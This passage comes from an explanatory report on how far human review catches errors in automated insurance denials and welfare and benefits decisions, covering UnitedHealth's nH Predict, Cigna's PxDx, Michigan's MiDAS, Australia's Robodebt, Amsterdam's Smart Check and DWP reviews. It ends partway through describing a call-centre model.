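In 2019 Medicaid plans refused requests at more than twice the rate of Medicare Advantage plans, and were much less likely to reverse a refusal on appeal. Of every 1,000 refusals, Medicaid patients or their doctors appealed 110 and won about 40, while those in Medicare Advantage appealed 75 and won about 62. Later stages of appeal overturned at most another one or two in either programme.

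Medicaid patients appealed more often, perhaps because doctors can appeal on a patient's behalf. The gap therefore arose during review rather than from a lack of appeals. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that Medicare Advantage plans examine appeals more carefully because they know an outsider will see any refusal they uphold. The outside reviewer overturned only 9% of the cases it received, which fits this explanation. But the figures can't rule out that Medicaid plans received weaker appeals.

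Medicaid patients who never appeal also have less protection than those in Medicare Advantage. The federal government checks a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals every year and collects data on every plan. Only 13 of the 37 states regularly checked whether a sample of Medicaid refusals was appropriate, and 15 did not use data on refusals for oversight. Twelve of the 115 Medicaid plans in the study refused more than a quarter of requests. The inspector general recommended automatic outside review for Medicaid in 2023, but the federal agency in charge did not say whether it agreed. In August 2026, KFF reported that Medicaid still had no such review.

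The gap in denial rates looks much smaller in 2025, at 14% against 12%, but some of the change comes from how KFF calculated its averages. It weighted insurers by membership because they did not have to publish how many requests they received. Counting requests instead gives a Medicare Advantage denial rate of 7.7% for 2024.

The average refusal rate depends on how insurers are weighted. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per Medicare Advantage member and refused 12.8% of requests, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and refused 4.2%. If they had equal numbers of members, their average refusal rate would be 8.5% weighted by members and about 6.4% weighted by requests. Both insurers refused roughly 13 requests per 100 members, but Elevance had a lower refusal rate because it required approval more often.

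### The refusals that nobody appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, according to KFF. That comes to about 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

The reversal rate of about 80% on appeal doesn't show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people don't choose at random which refusals to appeal. A doctor is more likely to spend time on a strong case, and a patient is more likely to persist if the treatment matters a lot. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

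A sample of refusals, appealed or not, gives a better estimate of the error rate. The inspector general's doctors reviewed such a sample for a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

Combining that result with the 2019 appeal figures gives a rough estimate of how many unreversed refusals were wrong. Out of 1,000 refusals, 130 were of requests that met the rules, and insurers reversed about 62 on appeal, leaving 938 in place. If all 62 reversals corrected errors, 68 errors remained, or about 7% of the 938. If all 62 came only from doctors sending better paperwork, 130 errors remained, or about 14%. Both figures are far below 80%. But if the same rates applied in 2024, between 260,000 and 520,000 wrongful refusals went uncorrected that year.

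Overturn rates are also a poor guide to a programme's quality. Traditional Medicare requires approval for only a few services, many of which the government chose because it suspected overuse. The programme refused 22.9% of requests in 2024, a much higher share than Medicare Advantage did. Yet in 2022, the last year with comparable data, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded. That could mean its first decisions were more accurate or its reviewers were less willing to reverse them.

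### Cigna's batches of 50

Cigna mainly insures people through their employers, so its customers are mostly not poor. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were using a system called PxDx to refuse payment in bulk. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and flagged claims that didn't match. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches of 50 without looking at individual medical records, according to *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026). They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna also kept scorecards of how many cases its doctors handled.

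Cigna has said that its PxDx system doesn't deny anyone care, because it handles claims for common, inexpensive tests that patients have already had. A refused claim can still leave the patient with a bill. Licensed doctors with full authority to overturn the software signed every refusal, but they had neither the time nor the information to find mistakes. In September 2026 Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over PxDx, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

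### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into a nursing facility to recover. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Lokken's estate and several other patients or their families are now suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

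UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that it compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Internal documents reported by the health news site STAT show that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, a human reviewer who disagreed with the software had a strong reason to keep quiet. UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

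UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, according to *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*. The company began using nH Predict in July 2019, but the timing alone doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

News stories often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, appeals reversed fewer than two refusals in every 1,000 and give almost no information about whether the other 998 were correct.

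The case now depends on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The judge let the plaintiffs argue breach of contract but dismissed several of their other legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. A ruling for the plaintiffs would enforce UnitedHealth's promise to its customers but would not establish a general right to human review.

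In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded the staff who recommended when care should end. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. It argued that the plaintiffs were wrong to assume that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later in the case.

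The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies all liability and disputes that the plaintiffs can represent other patients. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until the end of December 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients, and the case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on September 1 the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

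UnitedHealth confirms in its answer that Lokken's side appealed and that the company did not cover his care after the refusal. His family paid to keep him in care, but paying did not get the decision reversed. A family without savings would probably have had to take him home while the appeals went on.

### Laws that require a clinician

Several states have responded to such cases by requiring a clinician to make or review refusals. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. Arizona has gone further since mid-2026 by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 refusals a minute would be hard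 to reconcile with Arizona's rule, but a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent on each case to enforce it.

These laws mostly help people with state-regulated insurance, such as those who buy a Marketplace plan or work for a small firm that buys insurance for its staff. Larger employers often pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. These self-funded plans cover most workers with employer insurance, and federal law exempts them from most state insurance rules. Many well-paid employees of large companies therefore get no protection from their state's clinician-review law.

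States also have little power to regulate Medicare Advantage, but federal rules already require a suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. Federal Medicaid rules contain a similar requirement, but plans don't always follow it. One state told the HHS Office of Inspector General that unqualified staff at a Medicaid plan had made final refusals without review by the plan's medical director. Other states found letters that did not explain the refusal or tell patients how to appeal.

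### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Older people can largely avoid prior authorisation by staying in traditional Medicare, which handled about two requests per 100 people in 2024, compared with 170 per 100 in Medicare Advantage. But traditional Medicare leaves patients with substantial costs, and many buy a supplementary policy to cover them. The choice is therefore easier for people who can afford the premiums, although Medicaid covers these costs for some of the poorest. This resembles Lévesque's analog privilege, since the advantage lies in staying out of the system.

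In January 2026 the government began to narrow this exemption. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot uses AI and other technology to check requests for selected services under traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implants that stimulate nerves, and some treatments for back and joint pain. The government pays technology companies to run the checks and gives them a share of the money they save, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

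WISeR adds a hurdle for patients in traditional Medicare without improving review for those in Medicare Advantage. Because it applies to rich and poor patients alike, it may reduce the advantage of being able to afford traditional Medicare. Its payment method also gives the companies a reason to refuse care, much as fixed payments do in Medicare Advantage. Whether their clinicians can resist that pressure will depend on how much time they have and how their employers judge them.

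### Income or type of insurance

Neither KFF nor the inspector general breaks appeals down by patients' income, so the nearest evidence is about refusals. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) examined claims from about 1.5 million privately insured Americans between 2017 and 2020 for services such as cancer screening, which insurers generally have to cover in full. Patients with household incomes below $30,000 had 43% higher odds of a refusal than those with high incomes. The poorer patients may have had less generous plans, or doctors whose offices made more billing errors. The result doesn't show who got a refusal reversed, but it suggests that poorer people with private insurance need review more often.

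The official figures point more clearly to the type of insurance. A poor 70-year-old in Medicare Advantage gets an automatic outside review, while a better-off 40-year-old with a Marketplace plan has to ask for one. Marketplace customers mostly earn too much for Medicaid, yet in 2025 their insurers refused a larger share of requests than Medicaid plans did and overturned a slightly smaller share on appeal. These groups need different kinds of care, so the comparison can't show that Marketplace insurers are stricter with identical cases, but it is evidence against the idea that review gets steadily better as income rises.

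The chance of getting a Medicaid denial reversed can also vary widely depending on which company runs the plan. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed Medicaid denials, while the other large Medicaid insurers with usable data overturned between 22% and 48%, according to KFF. UnitedHealth also denied 11% of standard requests in Medicaid, compared with 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in the Marketplace, so its poorest members had the lowest denial rate.

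Income still matters for the poorest people, because most people in Medicaid qualify through low income, and their right to an outside medical review depends on the state. Self-funded employer plans cover many of the best-paid workers but publish no data on prior authorisation, so nobody can tell whether their members find it easier to get a refusal reversed.

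## Welfare fraud detection: what changed when people were taken out or put back

Governments in Michigan and Australia stopped using staff to decide which benefit recipients to accuse of owing money, and later reviews showed how many of the accusations were correct. Welfare fraud systems therefore provide evidence about human review that the tax and insurance figures do not.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

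From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed unemployment benefit while working. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records. Claims covered particular weeks, but many employers reported only quarterly wage totals, so the agency spread each total evenly over the quarter.

Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully claims benefit for the other seven weeks. Averaging those earnings over the quarter gives $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden seven weeks of earnings. This can happen to anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter, and unemployment benefit is meant for people who lose their jobs. Even when someone was overpaid, a finding of fraud requires intent to deceive the agency, which a wage total can't show.

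The software decided some cases itself, while an investigator handled others after the software had raised them. The agency later re-examined both groups and published the results in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| | Computer alone | Computer, then investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
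| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the automated cases. Michigan Public's *State review* described that 2016 review, which covered a little over 20,000 cases. If the 93% applies to 20,000 of the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed about 77% of the rest. The best estimate for all the computer-only findings is therefore 85%. Across both groups, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service.

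None of the people in these two groups had appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. If Michigan had relied on appeals alone, the 43,928 findings would have stood, however good the judges were.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some false accusations, but it doesn't prove it, because cases weren't assigned to investigators at random and those they received may have had stronger evidence. The agency was also reviewing its own work under political pressure. A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing, since in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

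The investigators' cases also show the limits of involving staff, because investigators had often accepted the same faulty wage averaging as the software. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed about half of these cases and reversed 47.5% of those. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have hidden earnings. Without averaging, the reversal rate could have been as low as 13%.

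Another 15% of reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency had received the information after the decision. Like the more accurate bail judges, investigators could help by using facts that the software lacked. Since August 2015, Michigan staff have made all fraud findings, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

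The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes sooner. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. After the review, the agency promised to refund $20.8 million.

### Robodebt and the missing compliance officer

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging over longer periods, often a whole financial year. For years before the scheme began in 2015, the Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, according to the Royal Commission on the scheme, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

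Each year the department had picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required employers to say what they had paid and when. The department might demand money only after these steps.

Robodebt removed most of this work. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or could not supply details the department accepted, the system averaged the employer's figure over the period, calculated a debt and added a 10% penalty. Some people confirmed the employer's annual total, which was often correct, without any warning that the department would average it and bill them.

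The department left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, and some people who did reply could not get payslips because their employers had closed. The department was asking about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

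From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed 43 years to check them all at the old rate, so the plan depended on taking officers out of the process.

The limited number of officers had also protected people. Officers could review only 20,000 files a year, so the department had to start with the files that had the strongest evidence. The Commission thought those files had probably already produced most of the money worth recovering. Robodebt removed that limit, so the department could pursue weak suspicions too.

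The officers' enquiries had also supplied evidence the law required. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average could not show. Without an officer to obtain those figures, many of the debts had no legal basis.

The government had expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The scheme saved about A$406 million but cost A$971 million to run and wind down, a net loss of A$565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted these costs from the Commission's findings in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

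Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could ignore the flaw in its method more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Tribunal members could cancel individual debts but had no authority over the scheme. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) reports that they corrected only 0.05% of robodebt errors and that tribunals help only people with the resources or social connections to pursue a case.

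Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first debt as zero, hoping to end that case. In the second, the government conceded that averaging could not prove a debt. Minister Bill Shorten partly credited legal aid lawyers with stopping the scheme. These publicly funded lawyers helped poor people get a ruling that individual reviews had failed to produce, and hundreds of thousands of others benefited from it.

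### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials remained involved throughout. The tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims and sent those with high scores to staff for checking. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that nobody told these staff why a claim had scored highly. They had the authority to clear a family but knew little more than that the software had flagged it. The algorithm also treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

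Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The algorithm was only part of the problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials began some investigations without it, and they often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake such as a missing signature. It is unclear how often they cleared a family that the software had flagged. But the scandal shows that a required human check can fail when the reviewer sees a warning without the reasons for it and must apply a harsh rule.

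### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system. The city's caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, call applicants in for interviews and visit their homes unannounced. These investigations could delay payments, and more than half found nothing wrong.

These applicants were getting human attention they did not want. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check could take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications that had problems. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

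Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how each input affects the result. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

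A flag from the model could not lead straight to a refusal. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes three stages, in which one official checked whether the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. These human checks were much stronger than those in the childcare scandal, but an applicant could still face an investigation before anyone found that the flag was wrong.

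The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that officials could disagree about which cases deserved investigation. The model therefore learned from past human judgements about a group that was much more likely than usual to be considered suspicious.

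In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants using four measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
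| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Such conflicts are hard to avoid when one group has more applications that need investigating, because making the groups equal on one measure will usually make them less equal on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

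The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before adopting software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. The bias against migrants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

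The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals again fared worse than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

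The comparison with caseworkers is less certain because accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human results from the same period to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot still shows that the model failed to meet the city's goals, but not that caseworkers would have done better with those applicants.

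In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's staff had wanted perhaps another year, but they could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

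Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the experiment from the start, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection applies to human screening too, because a large share of the people investigated will have done nothing wrong, whoever picks the applications.

### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

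Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says that staff, not software, decide benefit claims. Since about 2022 it has used a machine learning model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for people waiting for their first regular one. According to Counsel magazine, the model gives each request a risk score, and staff review those above a threshold.

*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior civil servant, reports that staff rejected around 7,000 of these high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. The letter doesn't give the number of high-risk requests staff approved, so nobody outside the department can tell whether staff often overrule the model or almost always follow it.

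DWP's fairness analyses found statistically significant differences by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple. Counsel magazine, citing the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that these differences appeared both in who was referred for review and in what happened afterwards. Human review does not remove differences in who is referred. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 people in one group and 50 of every 1,000 in another, and 80% of the flags are wrong in both. Even if staff make no mistakes, 80 honest people in the first group wait while someone checks their request, compared with 40 in the second.

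DWP also checks existing Universal Credit claims through its Targeted Case Review programme, in which staff may ask claimants for documents such as bank statements. By March 2025 about 6,000 people were conducting these reviews, which had covered 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. In 2024–25 staff found mistakes in 20% of the claims they reviewed and none in the other 80%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

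In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for these reviews. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the government replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. Both statements can be true because DWP treats these reviews as checks on accuracy rather than fraud investigations, although the claimant still has to produce the evidence.

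A good model could spare many people with correct claims from review. Staff currently find mistakes in 20% of the claims they review, so to find 1,000 claims with mistakes they must also check 4,000 correct ones. If a model doubled the rate to 40%, they would check only 1,500 correct claims to find the same number. But DWP expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, so it may use a better model to find more mistakes rather than to review fewer people.

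*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes the case of a woman in Bristol it calls Jane. Her case shows that someone can receive a lot of human attention without getting help. Nothing suggests that an algorithm selected her. DWP reviewed her claim from August 2024 to July 2025 and told her to repay nearly £2,000. It opened another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and began another in November.

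Jane's doctor had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk, but DWP ignored her several requests to speak to its welfare team. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints about DWP, upheld two of her complaints, one about wrong advice on service charges. DWP told her on the day of the second ruling that she would face no more reviews. Many officials had examined her claim, but she needed someone who would listen and could stop the process.

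Her experience may be unusual. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of these reviews and is based on interviews with 22 claimants. The interviews show what a review can be like, but there are too few of them to show how often reviews go wrong.

### How governments treat richer suspects

No study compares a welfare fraud system with a similar system for richer people, so the closest comparison is with tax. Governments also use software to select wealthy taxpayers, but some of those taxpayers have a named official to deal with, such as an HMRC compliance manager. Robodebt's designers left out the phone number. A wealthy taxpayer's accountant would also probably notice that an agency had spread six months' pay over a year, while a welfare recipient had to work this out from an unexplained debt notice.

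Tax authorities, like welfare agencies, expect people to keep records and prove what they claim. The difference in treatment is clearer when the government demands money. An American who challenges a bill for extra tax in the Tax Court generally doesn't have to pay until the case ends, whereas Australia took money for alleged robodebts out of people's current benefits.

Australian law also gave welfare recipients less protection than other debtors. A 2016 act removed a six-year limit on the government's power to sue for welfare debts. This exposed recipients to claims so old that neither they nor a careful reviewer might be able to find the payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit and saw no reason to put recipients "on any different footing from other debtors". Many of those other debtors are also poor, so the difference in protection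 was not simply between rich and poor.

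## Benefits eligibility: whether an applicant can reach someone able to change the decision

The people in the fraud cases were already receiving benefits when a government accused them of taking too much. Eligibility decisions come earlier, when someone first applies, and again at each renewal. A wrong refusal creates no debt, but the applicant goes without the benefit until somebody corrects the error.

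### From application to notice

The steps in SNAP, the American food aid programme, are common in other programmes too:

1. The applicant fills in a form about income, household and costs.
2. The agency compares the answers with other records, such as wage data.
3. A caseworker interviews the applicant, often by phone, and may ask for documents such as payslips.
4. Software applies the rules to the facts on file and calculates the benefit.
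5. The agency sends a notice of the result, which should explain how to appeal.
6. Recipients go through another interview every 6 to 12 months to keep the benefit.

An official can most easily prevent a mistake at the interview, by asking about an odd figure before it counts against the applicant. After the decision notice, the applicant has to appeal. A mistake may go uncorrected because no official handles the case, the applicant can't reach the official who does, or that official can't change the result.

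### Arkansas: nurses who could no longer set the hours

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people on Medicaid with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can live at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help they needed. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into ARChoices and began to set the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The formula used people's answers to an assessment to sort them into groups, each with a set number of hours.

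Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, leaving them with too little care, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. That average covers only the plaintiffs, but many others in the 8,800-person programme also lost hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the plaintiffs' favour.

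In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The ruling concerned how the state had adopted the formula and gave nobody a right to have a nurse decide. The department proposed an emergency rule to reinstate the formula, and legislators approved it the same week. The lower court held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019, Arkansas Online reported. A dissenting justice wrote that the department had got around the ban by "running to the legislature".

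The state could not go back to relying on nurses to set care hours. CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. In an email that Arkansas Online quotes, a CMS official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". A nurse who saw during a home visit that someone needed more help had no power to grant more hours.

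CMS's concern was reasonable, because two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs. But a formula can treat everyone consistently and still give them all too little. A state could reduce both risks by starting from the formula's figure and letting nurses change it if they gave written reasons. Arkansas instead replaced the formula in January 2019 with standards that assign an amount of time to each task a person needs help with.

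### Idaho: a budget without an explanation

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care outside institutions. Independent assessors evaluated each person, and a formula turned their findings into a budget, according to *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* on Midpage, a legal research service. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's variables and weights, and many people's budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for the cut, according to Midpage. A person's care could not cost more than the budget unless the person appealed.

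People could therefore appeal to someone with the power to raise their budget, but they had little chance of showing the figure was wrong without knowing how the state had calculated it. A group of them sued, and a federal court stopped the cuts while the case went on. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order extending this protection to other participants and applicants, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

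In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that Idaho "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards, according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the ACLU of Idaho, part of the civil liberties group that brought the case. In the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), Winmill noted that moving disabled people out of institutions can save money as well as improve care, so an unduly low budget may not save money. In June, Winmill's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) declared that participants could inspect and copy the unaltered information behind their budgets. It left open whether they could also see material from the assessment test.

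The same problem came up when Idaho considered a new assessment tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The state asked the court for permission to withhold the manual. A magistrate judge refused, writing that keeping it from people even during an appeal "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho.

Winning in court did not quickly produce a better system. Idaho agreed in a 2016 settlement to develop a new way of setting budgets, with input from participants and their families. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still has not put a fair system in place.

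*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that telling people the reasons for a decision does not help them challenge it unless they can also check the evidence. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of this gap, since people with strong cases or good lawyers are more likely to get the evidence. The Idaho case illustrates the point more clearly, because participants needed the calculations before they could say what was wrong with them.

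### Missouri: a required interview and a phone nobody answered

Missouri's food-aid staff had the authority that the Arkansas nurses had lost, but many applicants couldn't get through to them. Federal rules require an interview before a state approves SNAP benefits, but Missouri has federal permission not to schedule it. The state sends applicants a letter telling them to call within five days, then a notice of a missed interview if they don't. It refuses the application if they haven't completed an interview within 30 days.

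*Due Process on Hold* reports that as many as half of Missouri's benefit refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview. Some applicants had called 10 to 20 times. Legal advocates who tried the line waited for hours before it cut them off.

In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit brought by applicants, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Missouri had violated their right to due process by refusing them food aid for failing to get an interview that its own system made too hard to get. *Due Process on Hold* describes this as apparently the first time a court had found that a call centre violated due process. An applicant's chance of getting aid depended on whether a call happened to get through, rather than on an error in a formula.

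All these applicants were poor, so the case can't show whether richer people would have reached someone sooner. But some SNAP applicants pay for calls by the minute, which makes waiting on hold harder for them.

In a Los Angeles experiment, letting people call for their interviews when it suited them increased approvals by 6%. Missouri offered similar flexibility, but its problem was that it didn't have enough staff to answer the phones.

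### Why a small staff shortage can cause many refusals

Someone who gives up on a call to a shop may buy elsewhere. SNAP applicants have no real alternative, so most of them call again, which makes the queue longer for everyone. In May 2026 the researchers published a mathematical model of this process. It takes account of:

- the number of new applicants and staff
- the average length of a call and the share of calls that settle the matter
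- how often recipients must renew
- how many people who hang up call back within hours, after several days or never

Suppose the call centre has more demand than it can handle and has settled into a steady pattern. The model then gives the number of people who give up for good each day:

*people lost = new applicants − (successful calls × share of successful calls not used for renewals)*

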